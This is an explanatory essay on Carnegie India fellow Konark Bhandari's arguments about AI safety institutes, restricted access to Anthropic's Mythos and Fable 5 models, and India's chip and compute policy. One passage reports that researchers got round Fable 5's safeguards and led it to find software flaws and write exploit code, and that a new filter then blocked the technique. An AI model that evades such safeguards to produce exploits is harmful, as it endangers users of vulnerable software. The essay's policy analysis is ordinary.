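# Konark Bhandari on AI Safety Institutes and India's Approach to AI Governance

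## Who is Konark Bhandari, and what has he written about AI?

Konark Bhandari is a lawyer and a fellow at Carnegie India, a research centre in New Delhi that is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He writes about semiconductors, competition law and export controls (government rules that restrict the sale or transfer of technology abroad). In 2026 he turned to artificial intelligence, particularly how India can secure the chips and models its AI plans depend on.

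India buys its advanced AI chips from abroad, and foreign companies own the strongest models. Bhandari thinks Indian policymakers take continued access to both too much for granted. His remedies are mostly industrial. He wants India to make some of the hardware other countries will need. But he also thinks India might have had early access to a powerful new American model in 2026 if it had built, among other things, AI safety institutes. These are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods and standards.

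### A competition lawyer at a think tank

Bhandari has a BA and LLB from Symbiosis Law School in Pune and a master's degree in corporate and financial services law from the National University of Singapore, according to his Carnegie Endowment profile, *Konark Bhandari*. He worked for several years in Singapore at the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in its South Asia practice group and its telecoms, media and technology team.

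His work at the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator, was closer to policy. In the chairperson's office, he prepared briefings on live cases and wrote speeches. He also sat on the internal coordination committee for the Commission's think tank on digital markets. Before joining Carnegie India, he was also a fellow at the Centre for the Digital Future, where he worked on how different jurisdictions regulate technology platforms.

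Bhandari's background as an antitrust official still shows in *Build, Not Buy* (2026), his fullest statement on AI, where he raises a danger to Indian developers that an engineer might well have left out. He warns that big AI companies could bundle their models with their own apps, or join with telecom operators to sell AI access together with cloud storage and security tools.

Carnegie India, founded in 2016, runs three programmes, on technology and society, political economy, and security studies. Bhandari works in the first, and was still a fellow there when *Build, Not Buy* came out on 31 July 2026. He also works on the regulation of India's space industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' contributor page, *Konark Bhandari*, he has researched technology transfer, and an American and an Indian industry association acknowledged his contributions to their joint assessment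 of India's readiness for chipmaking.

Carnegie's publications carry a notice that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are the authors' own. Bhandari's opinions are therefore separate from those of Carnegie India and his colleagues. Two of those colleagues, Amlan Mohanty and Tejas Bharadwaj, wrote Carnegie India's essay making the case for an Indian safety institute, while Bhandari's own remarks on such bodies take up a short passage of *Build, Not Buy*. Carnegie India was nonetheless a "knowledge partner" to one of the working groups at the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, and it held an official event in the run-up.

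### From chips to AI

Bhandari's work on semiconductors came before his work on AI. In October 2022 he spoke at a Carnegie India event on the subject. The event summary, *From Chip Taker to Chip Maker* (2022), describes a modest plan for India to start with "mature" chips, which need smaller factories. Design and packaging firms would gather around those factories and later attract more advanced manufacturing.

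Four publications followed in 2023. In March, Bhandari's *Forging a High-Technology Partnership Between the United States and India* presented reform of US export controls as a way to build closer technology ties. In May, in *Is India "Ready" for Semiconductor Manufacturing?*, he suggested that India, whose technological strength was in software, should now look at hardware. A working paper, *The Geopolitics of the Semiconductor Industry and India's Place in It*, came out in June. In November, *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* addressed the problem that India was entering partnerships to get better access to advanced technology just as export controls were becoming routine.

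The next two texts dealt with India's technology ties with the United States. *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls* (September 2024) examined how the partnership had shaped the controls and how the controls might affect it. In October, Bhandari and Carnegie India's director, Rudra Chaudhuri, published *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (2024), an assessment of the bilateral programme of that name. They credit the programme with pushing India towards deregulation and with changing how American officials handle export-control questions.

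*The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (2025), published in April, covers chip supply chains under the programme that succeeded iCET. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations published Bhandari's memo on the tensions between American and Indian priorities in export controls. In August, he assessed the Indian government's chip programme in *India’s Semiconductor Mission* (2025) and saw an industry with "green shoots".

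None of those titles mentions AI. That changed around the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, the fourth in a series of international AI summits and the first held in the developing world. Two months before it, Bhandari gave an interview to the news agency ANI, which The Tribune published as *India accelerating semiconductor ambitions, entering decisive new phase* (2025). Most of the interview concerns chips and critical minerals, but he also described an Indian approach to AI that would centre on giving poorer people access to computing power, unlike America's commercial model and China's state-led one. He also asked whether foreign companies would train their models on Indians' data, but did not answer the question.

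Between March and July 2026, Bhandari published frequently on a range of subjects. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026) covers a US-led declaration on AI and semiconductor supply chains, which India joined on the summit's last day. Later in March, he contributed a chapter on technology strategy to Vaishnav, Lalwani and colleagues' *India and a Changing Global Order* (2026), contrasting India's technology partnerships with the tariffs the United States had imposed the previous August. He also examined the Indian cabinet's decision to amend its restrictions on investment from neighbouring countries, especially China. In April, he published an essay on compute, the processing power that AI needs, in Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues' *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), a Carnegie India collection on the summit. In June, he discussed an agreement between the Indian manufacturer Tata Electronics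 and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, in *India’s Semiconductor Ecosystem Is Maturing* (2026). He published *Build, Not Buy* at the end of July.

Of these six texts, only the April essay and *Build, Not Buy* are mainly about India's AI policy, and both approach it through hardware. His spoken work has kept to his older themes. For Carnegie India's podcast, *Interpreting India*, he interviewed Edward Fishman, who wrote a book on American economic warfare, and another episode with him covers export controls, sanctions and trusted partnerships. Bhandari offers an account of why a country might be refused a technology, rather than a theory of AI safety, and he had spent three years on chips before he applied that account to AI models.

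### What AI safety institutes do

The first AI safety institutes grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Mohanty and Bharadwaj write in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that before the summit, companies would brief officials on the possible risks of their "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time. Governments relied largely on the developers' own account. At Bletchley, the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. The United Kingdom launched an institute to do such testing and coordinate research, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon followed.

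An institute of this kind usually runs on public money. Its staff evaluate models and advise ministers on how to handle the risks they find. By June 2024 the British institute had tested five models. Beyond that the designs differ a good deal:

| Jurisdiction | Where the government put the institute, or what powers it has |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | New body, without regulatory powers |
| United States | Inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards body |
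| Singapore | An existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| European Union | The EU AI Office, which can use legal powers under the EU's AI Act |

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their institutes in an international network to share testing resources and findings. India had signed the Bletchley declaration, but it did not sign this statement or the leaders' declaration that led to the network. It did join a broader ministerial statement at Seoul that also endorsed the idea of safety institutes. Mohanty and Bharadwaj saw the ministerial statement as a sign of political interest in a national institute and urged the government to start discussing one.

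Governments then began to use the word "safety" less. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues, Bharadwaj counts the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration: fifteen at Bletchley, fourteen at Seoul, six at Paris in 2025 and none at Delhi in 2026, where the phrase used was "secure and trusted" AI. Word counts are a crude measure, though, and the institutes kept testing. According to Bharadwaj, they now look harder at threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A working group at Delhi also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing resources for developing countries.

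### India's two missions

Bhandari criticises Indian AI policy by comparing two government programmes. The Union Cabinet approved the newer one, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees). Bhandari notes that around ₹4,568 crore of that, or 44 per cent, was for computing capacity. The original goal was 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used to train and run AI models. By late 2025 India had assembled about 38,000, and at the 2026 summit it announced a target of 100,000 by the end of that year.

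Besides hardware, the mission has to improve data, foster Indian-made AI, attract talent, finance start-ups and "ensure ethical AI development and use". Safety is the seventh of its "pillars", as Mohanty and Bharadwaj point out, so an Indian safety institute would fit naturally there.

India launched the India Semiconductor Mission in 2021 to bring chipmakers and their suppliers to the country. Its first phase had ₹76,000 crore, all of which the government had allocated by December 2025, Bhandari told ANI in the interview that The Tribune published. That is more than seven times the AI mission's whole budget, which matters when comparing the two missions' results. According to a government paper quoted in w.media's *India lays the roadmap for democratizing access to AI*, the semiconductor mission has ten approved projects. In July 2026 Bhandari said two of the plants were close to commercial-scale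 production: the American company Micron's chip assembly and testing plant in Gujarat, and Tata's packaging plant in Assam. A second phase, announced in the 2026 budget, concentrates on equipment, materials and design.

### Guidelines before laws

India governs AI mainly through guidelines and existing laws, such as its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, and has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. It has set out its AI policy in a series of papers. The office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, who counsels the government on science, published a report on developing governance guidelines in January 2025. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its own paper on AI governance that November, and the adviser's office then released three white papers between December 2025 and March 2026.

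The first of the three is about access to AI infrastructure. It proposes that India treat compute, datasets and models as shared digital goods, starting with common standards and access rules and gradually moving towards a coordinated exchange of computing power. The second sets out a "techno-legal" approach, in which developers build legal requirements and ways to enforce them into a system's design, so that compliance does not depend only on a regulator acting afterwards. The third is about Indian-made foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build applications.

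Officials present this as a choice to spread AI first, and in a 2026 press release the government referred to an "AI diffusion" strategy. Chaudhuri defended the same order of priorities in December 2025, in remarks that the Lokmat Times reported under the headline *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). The government also prefers soft rules in related fields. In August 2025 it withdrew a draft Digital Competition Bill that would have placed EU-style obligations on large platforms. Bhandari, in his chapter for Vaishnav and colleagues, connects the withdrawal with American trade pressure. Thirteen companies voluntarily signed up to the Delhi summit's commitments on frontier AI. They agreed to publish aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that AI serves poorly.

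A country can regulate lightly and still test models, as Britain does with an institute that has no power to compel anyone. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argue that a national capacity for testing could even help India avoid burdensome regulation, so they expect the private sector to support an institute.

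## What has Bhandari said about AI safety institutes, and does his argument hold?

Bhandari's case for AI safety institutes rests on access to American models. The events he cites in *Build, Not Buy* show that a company or government can keep a model from Indian users, sometimes at a few hours' notice, but they are much weaker evidence that an institute would have helped. Later in 2026, the Indian government did get the model he had in mind, but it went to the country's cybersecurity agency.

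Bhandari does not appear to have written anything on the design of an Indian institute, or on the international network of institutes.

### The argument

Bhandari offers two pieces of evidence that India cannot count on getting chips and models from abroad. One is a US plan from January 2025 to cap most countries' imports of AI chips. The other concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company held it back from the public. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

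1. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about forty organisations. Thirty-nine were American, and the other was the United Kingdom's institute.
2. India was left out. This was a "wake-up call" for anyone who thought the size of the Indian market would win it preferential access.
3. India has not yet built safety institutes, frameworks for evaluating and testing models, or "enterprise-grade security infrastructure".
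4. If it had, it might have earned early access.

He also cites a US government order in June that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to another model, Fable 5. He thinks the order departed from the Commerce Department's usual guidance and made American export controls, which had until then targeted chips, look less predictable.

Bhandari says only that an institute "might" have led to access, and he lists it alongside two other factors. He doesn't explain why any of the three would have swayed Anthropic. His only evidence for a link is that the one foreign recipient was an institute.

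Bhandari treats an institute more as a credential, a way for India to show that it can be trusted with a strong model. This is unusual, because the standard argument for an institute is that government testers may catch a dangerous model before it does damage. The idea is a natural one for someone who studies export controls. The 2025 chip plan would similarly have let countries get past the lower caps by giving Washington government-to-government assurances.

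### Who got Mythos Preview, and why

Bhandari's account is broadly correct. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was in the group Anthropic announced on 7 April. India's finance minister called a meeting with the heads of banks, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology opened talks with Anthropic.

His numbers are less reliable. His count of 39 American organisations and one British one matches the figure of forty in press reports from April, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about the programme through which the company shared the model, puts the initial group at "roughly 50". If Anthropic is right, his count must be incomplete. He still seems right that early access favoured American and British organisations, since Madhyamam's *Indian organisations gain access to Anthropic's Mythos AI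 model* also describes the early programme as limited to those two countries.

A more serious problem for the argument is that Project Glasswing, which gave these organisations the model, was meant to secure software that many people depend on. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to ProKerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that it and Anthropic were prioritising "internet-critical companies and open-source maintainers". Apple presumably got Mythos Preview because a flaw in its software exposes an enormous number of people, and would have got it whether or not the United States had a testing institute. An Indian institute could not have made an Indian company's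 software that widely used.

Anthropic used similar criteria when it expanded the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A major attack on India's payment or identity systems could affect well over that number.

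But each newcomer also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and Bhandari's argument is strongest here. Some Indian bodies might well have failed a security check in April. That would support the third item on his list, security infrastructure, but would offer little support for the first.

Other countries' institutes also pose a problem for his argument. By his own count, the first group did not include the institutes in Japan and Singapore, the EU's AI Office, or South Korea, so having an institute was clearly not enough to be included. Britain's institute may have stood out because of its record. It had been testing companies' models since soon after the Bletchley summit, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) names it among the bodies that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

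Some of the other institutes may have joined in June, since Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries. The company said "safety testers" would be among its priorities for later expansions, so a good institute might help a country's case in future, even though testers were not the main concern in the spring.

### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

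Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. It applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

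According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do the same. The company nonetheless trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Bhandari's essay came out a month later, and he mentions neither the lifting of the controls nor the June expansion of Glasswing.

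These omissions make the situation look more settled than it was, but the episode still supports his general worry. One letter cut Indian users off from an Anthropic model they had been using for three days. OpenAI was affected too. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

However, the order does not support the case for institutes, because it covered every foreign national. British users lost access to Fable 5 even though Britain's institute had helped test its safeguards, so an Indian institute would not have protected India's access.

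Nationality seems to have counted first when the US relaxed the controls in June, though a respected institute might still help a country get access early. The US government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, and four days later Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its other partners, domestic and foreign. The testers who had a say were also from an American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the renamed US institute). Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

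### How India got access

A few Indian organisations got access to Mythos Preview in the June expansion. Metro Vaartha, citing unnamed sources, reported that there were fewer than ten, including both government and private bodies. Yet on 3 July the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said India was still talking to the Americans about joining Project Glasswing.

The two reports are probably about different models. Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) describes the ministry as seeking Mythos 5, the newer version, which at that point had been restored only to American organisations.

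Before the ministry had an answer, CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, set up a sandbox (an isolated environment for tests) and used other AI models there to look for weaknesses, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Krishnan estimated that existing models could handle roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the work. The later report instead applies this figure to the share of Mythos's capabilities that the substitutes offered.

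CERT-In finally got access to Mythos itself in early November. Ministry sources quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* said the agency would start slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026), a month later Anthropic was working with CERT-In on cyber defence and planning an applied AI lab in India for early 2027.

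Anthropic has not given details of the arrangement, which followed months of talks with the company and with Washington. During that time Anthropic was also hiring senior staff in India and courting Indian businesses. The size of India's market, which Bhandari thinks people were wrong to rely on, may therefore have helped bring the arrangement about, though more slowly than they had hoped. This is a guess, but it fits the sequence of events at least as well as the idea that India lacked the right institutions in April and had acquired them by November.

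Bhandari also treats two kinds of access as one. Government testers get a model early to find out how dangerous it is, while Glasswing partners get it to find and fix flaws in their own software. A testing institute is a qualification for the first kind, but India mainly wanted the second. Krishnan spoke of using Anthropic's systems to "stress-test" India's.

I think a narrower version of the argument works better. A competent institute could plausibly get the Indian government an early look at new models, as Britain's does. This would be useful because officials would learn what attackers might soon be able to do. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. But a bank in Mumbai would still need its own access to such a model, or some other way to find flaws in its own systems.

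*The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, starts from the same unequal access but makes the more mundane recommendation that India update or replace the old computer systems in its critical infrastructure. This would help whether or not an American company shares a model.

### What his colleagues wanted from an institute

Two earlier Carnegie India essays make the case for an institute without relying on early access to anything.

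In June 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj wanted India to have an AI safety institute mainly for its expertise. India was already developing its own safety tools, and an institute could give that work technical and institutional backing. They also hoped it would keep India involved in international discussions of AI safety and promote "interoperability", or compatibility between countries' testing frameworks, which would help companies that sell in several markets.

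Later events support this last point in one respect. India did not join the international network at its founding, and in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A country that wants to influence how others measure advanced AI needs people who can measure it, which is a reason to build an institute even if no company ever shares a restricted model with it.

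(Mohanty has since changed sides of the table, so to speak. He became Anthropic's head of policy in India in April 2026, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. The essay predates the job by almost two years.)

Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, was less committed to the idea of an institute. He found Indian opinion divided. Supporters thought an institute on India's terms could supply testing skills the government lacked and bridge rich and poor countries, so that the rich ones did not write all the norms. Sceptics in industry and government feared another regulator in a field where many ministries were already involved. Some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

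Chaudhuri proposed a different kind of body, which "does not even need to be called an institute". It might be based at a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects, and leave regulation to the ministries. Researchers from Kenya or Nauru would work there with Germans and Americans on uses of AI in farming, water or health. They would have cheap computing power and open-source models they could adapt with local data.

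Chaudhuri's plan has a lot to like, but an institute that followed it would be a poor credential of the kind Bhandari has in mind. A company deciding whether to hand over a dangerous model will want to know how secure the recipient is and how well it can test the model. A lab for agricultural applications that is open to visitors from all over the world offers little reassurance on either point, so the more closely an Indian institute follows the plan, the less it is likely to help with access to such models.

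In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024), of the New Delhi think tank The Dialogue, takes a position somewhere in between. She wanted the institute to focus on AI applications in sectors such as health and finance, and on harms particular to India's languages and cultures. But she also wanted it to advise policymakers, and to have good funding and first-rate researchers.

### The institute India already has

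India has had an AI safety institute, at least on paper, since well before Bhandari's essay. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced it on 30 January 2025 and promised a "techno-legal approach", according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). The IndiaAI Safety Institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe and Trusted" pillar. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities, research bodies and private companies join a central hub and take on projects.

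The minister announced eight safety projects at the same time. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, is on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Editorji's *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting-edge solutions for Deepfake Detection* reported that the ministry chose five more projects under the same pillar in October 2025, on detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and testing the security of AI systems. In March 2026, a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), still described a hub-and-spoke arrangement with work on ten themes.

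The institute's staff size and budget are unclear. Funding for the mission as a whole has been tight. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut its estimate of the mission's 2025–26 spending from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the following year. That money must cover all of the mission's work, including its computing capacity.

Bhandari does not mention the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Read literally, his statement that India has not yet built safety institutes was eighteen months out of date. He could reply that he did not mean a set of university projects on deepfakes and bias, and I think that would be fair. Later in the essay he lists "the infrastructure to evaluate frontier AI safely" among the things India knows it lacks, and there is no public sign that the institute tests frontier models before release, as Britain's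 does.

But India already had a body called an AI safety institute in April 2026, and it did not get the country into the first group. If institutions of this kind earn access at all, they do so through skilled staff, secure facilities and a record of useful testing, which take years to build. There is little evidence of what the institute itself was doing in late 2026. The ministry was preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation that would cover safety, and CERT-In had been given the experiments with Mythos.

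## Why does Bhandari think India's AI policy buys too much and builds too little?

Bhandari complains that India has spent its AI money on other countries' chips and is as easy to cut off as before. A country that makes a part the whole industry needs can bargain for access to other parts instead of relying on sellers' goodwill. He is right that India depends on foreign suppliers. His evidence that its chip programme has outdone its AI programme is weaker, and the parts he wants India to make may be too easy to copy to give it much bargaining power.

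### The two missions compared

Bhandari gives the IndiaAI Mission credit for having some 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, almost four times its original goal. But he doubts that "acquiring GPUs is the same as building an AI future". He says the India Semiconductor Mission put together a small team of industry experts, skipped the concept notes and "simply delivered".

Bhandari says that most of the government's five AI papers of 2025 and 2026 mention compute only as something to procure. This is a little unfair, since three of the five are about governance and wouldn't be expected to include a plan to manufacture chips. The criticism fits the December 2025 white paper on AI infrastructure much better. In his April essay for Singh and colleagues, Bhandari called that paper "thoughtful" but mainly domestic. It is a plan for sharing compute among Indians, and it leaves open how India will secure that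 compute. He thinks India can't take that for granted after the American chip caps of January 2025 and the restrictions on Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

Figures from later in 2026 partly support him. The mission's latest bidding round is for 10,000 more GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). That would raise the total from 38,000 to about 48,000, less than half of the 100,000 the government wanted by the end of the year. Yet a senior official told the newspaper that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government will probably encourage the suppliers to sell computing time abroad. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the mission had granted 237 projects about 9.3 million GPU hours by July. That is roughly ten days' use of each of the 38,000 chips, although that figure may leave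 out time on chips reserved for teams that train large models.

The claim that the semiconductor mission "outperformed" the AI mission is harder to support. The semiconductor mission started more than two years earlier with over seven times the money, and the funding gap is growing. On 15 July 2026, the cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore (1.27 trillion rupees) for its second phase, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). By the end of June, the first phase had ten approved plants and a pilot production line at Sanand in Gujarat, with four more units due within a year, according to IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). Bhandari says only that the Micron and Tata plants are close to commercial-scale production. Ashwath Rao, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Business Today (2026)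 in May that India was strong in chip design but still had "limited manufacturing maturity".

Bhandari also emphasizes the memorandum between Tata Electronics and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. But a memorandum is not an order for machines, and ASML's chief executive had said some time earlier that the company had no immediate plans to manufacture or do research in India, according to Entrepreneur India's *No Immediate Plans For Manufacturing Or R&D In India*.

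The semiconductor mission also buys a great deal. Tata is building its chip factory at Dholera in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, PSMC, and wants to equip it with Dutch machines. But this equipment stays useful for longer than GPUs do. Bhandari noted in June that most chipmaking equipment works for several decades, and a factory also trains people and attracts suppliers. Sahdev (2026) estimates in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that a GPU is out of date within a few years and close to scrap after about eight.

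### Cheap access to expensive chips

The December 2025 white paper draws on India's experience with digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared identity and payment systems that public and private services build on. "DPI for AI" would similarly share compute, so that a small company could use hardware it can't afford to buy. Bhandari objects that this would change who can use the chips without lowering their cost. He compares it to subsidising a bus service on an expensive toll road.

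Suppose an imported GPU costs its operator ₹100 an hour, including the chip, the power and the building. The government pays ₹60 of this and a start-up pays ₹40. Then a tariff or a rush of American orders raises the cost to ₹150. If the subsidy stays at ₹60, the start-up's price more than doubles, to ₹90. To hold that price at ₹40, the government has to pay ₹110, and a fixed budget then covers only about 55 per cent as many hours.

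Real prices show a similar gap. Business Standard reports that winning bids in the mission's first three rounds averaged nearly ₹115 per GPU hour. Sahdev puts the price to users at about ₹65. An official said suppliers would have to charge foreign customers more than they had bid, so the full commercial cost is probably above ₹115.

But sharing can lower the underlying cost in a way that Bhandari leaves out. If the GPU in the example sits idle half the time, its operator has to recover nearly ₹200 for each hour of use. An exchange that found customers for the idle hours could bring this back towards ₹100. Officials see little demand for the chips India already has, so filling idle hours may be worth more at the moment than a lower import price.

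Sahdev also thinks the mission spends too much on GPUs, but his reason is that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help. He argues that public money should instead go into data in India's many languages, which nobody else will provide. His argument is stronger if the concern is affordability. But Bhandari worries more that a foreign government might block the sale, which falling prices would not prevent.

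### Finding a bottleneck

In the April essay, Bhandari borrows the idea of "leveraging bottlenecks" from other Carnegie scholars. Under this approach, a country finds a point that AI progress has to pass through before it can have real effects, and builds its economic and foreign policy around that point. He does not propose that India make its own GPUs, and the candidate bottlenecks he named at that stage were close to what India already does.

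One opportunity was the central processing unit (CPU). This is the general-purpose chip that works alongside GPUs in a data centre. Bhandari points out that AI companies were using CPUs more heavily, and that demand for Intel's data-centre CPUs rose in late 2025. Assembling, packaging and testing CPUs is easier than making the best GPUs, and India's new plants could do some of that work. He also hoped India could move beyond assembling Apple's devices, a business he credits with $50 billion of exports, and supply parts of the chips inside them.

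To choose well, the government would need to know what the industry is short of. Bhandari found a model in an order the petroleum ministry issued when the US-Iran conflict disrupted gas supplies. It required companies from refiners to city gas distributors to report their production, imports, stocks and consumption. He wants similar data on AI hardware, including circuit boards, server racks, cooling systems and transformers, so that India can anticipate demand and find out where a data centre could get power.

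By July he had a bolder example in ASML. In the 1990s the company was a distant third to Nikon and Canon, and it depended on the German company Zeiss for lenses it could not make. It worked with Zeiss on the optics and in 1998 formed a European consortium to research extreme ultraviolet light, a way of printing much finer circuits that many people thought too expensive and speculative. Later it won the support of Intel, which did not want to depend on a single supplier. ASML is now the only company that makes machines for printing circuits this way. Bhandari wants India to work with partners on a hard problem that the market needs solved, rather than copy ASML's product.

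His main suggestion is advanced packaging. A large AI model needs data faster than an ordinary memory chip can deliver it, so manufacturers stack memory chips into "high-bandwidth memory" and place the stacks right beside the processor. The stacks and processor sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with fine wiring that connects them to each other and to the base of the package. The shorter distances improve performance without a newer generation of processor. Interposers need only 65-nanometre manufacturing, a technology several generations old, and Bhandari thinks India could "easily" build the facilities to make them. The stacks also get hot, so he sees opportunities in liquid cooling. NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, wants India to be among the world's top three in advanced packaging.

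Bhandari's call for "strategic leverage" in April and his call to "build" in July are basically the same position. He opposed a "sovereignty moonshot" in April, and in July he said he was not arguing that India should attempt everything. In both essays, he wants India to specialise and others to come to depend on it. But he was more willing to take risks in July. In April he discussed the danger that the AI investment boom would collapse, while in July he urged India to look for "unknown unknowns", needs that the leading AI countries do not yet know they have. A government can't easily budget for those, so his CPU proposal is more usable.

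Under either version, India would still import GPUs at world prices, so making interposers would not directly address his own objection to DPI for AI. It would help only if India could use its place in the supply chain to negotiate better terms.

### Would packaging give India leverage?

Bhandari says packaging is attractive partly because most American export controls apply instead to chipmaking equipment, design software and advanced AI chips. In Bhandari's view, India could therefore expand in packaging "unhindered by any export control issues". That is too strong, because in December 2024 the US Commerce Department put high-bandwidth memory under export control, mainly to keep it from China. The controls restrict where an Indian plant's customers can sell the finished product, though they do not stop the plant from buying the memory.

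The following month the department also gave packaging companies a role in enforcement. Under a new rule, it would presume that a logic chip made with a 16-nanometre process or better was a restricted AI chip. A packaging company on an approved list could overcome that presumption, among other ways, by confirming that the chip had too few transistors to be restricted. Packagers outside the list could still take the work, but chip designers would have a reason to choose an approved rival. An Indian company that wanted this business would therefore need Washington's approval, and Bhandari hopes India can escape that dependence.

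His claim is stronger for the bare interposer, since 65 nanometres is far from the threshold, but the machines that make it can still come with conditions. Bhandari wrote in June that India and the Netherlands would have to agree on rules for re-exporting ASML's technology, and that India had tightened its own controls on advanced lithography tools in September 2025.

A more basic problem is that a product India can easily make would give it little bargaining power. ASML has leverage because nobody else can make its best machines, and chipmakers only began using them in volume around 2019, two decades after the consortium formed. If India can easily make interposers, so can many other countries, and a customer who dislikes India's terms can buy from one of them. The same is true of CPU packaging, which Bhandari recommends because it is less demanding. An easy product might still earn India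 a good deal of money and experience, and could lead to harder ones.

ASML is also in a less comfortable position than the July essay suggests. Bhandari noted in June that since 2023 the company has been largely unable to sell its advanced equipment to China, one of its biggest markets. Because its equipment is indispensable, ASML has power over its customers, but governments also have a strong reason to control the company.

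### The case for applications

Many people in India would rather focus on the application layer, meaning the products people use, and leave the models and chips to others. Chaudhuri made this case in remarks The Tribune published in December 2025. He said India cares about what AI can do now for farmers, patients and students, and gave the example of 16 million farmers who receive AI guidance on crops in 19 or 20 languages. Little in chip packaging is likely to help so many people so soon.

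Bhandari replies that applications are only as secure as the models and chips they run on. If a supplier withdraws the model, the farmers lose the advice. He says he is not against applications, only against "prematurely closing off possibilities" by assuming that India's role ends with them.

Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, argues that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries and that they should aim for "managed interdependence". Her main example is a supercomputer that the Emirati company G42 and its partners will build in India, with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian data rules. Bhandari would probably accept the principle, since leverage is a way of managing interdependence. But the supercomputer is the kind of project he warns about, because India would still depend on the United States for the chips.

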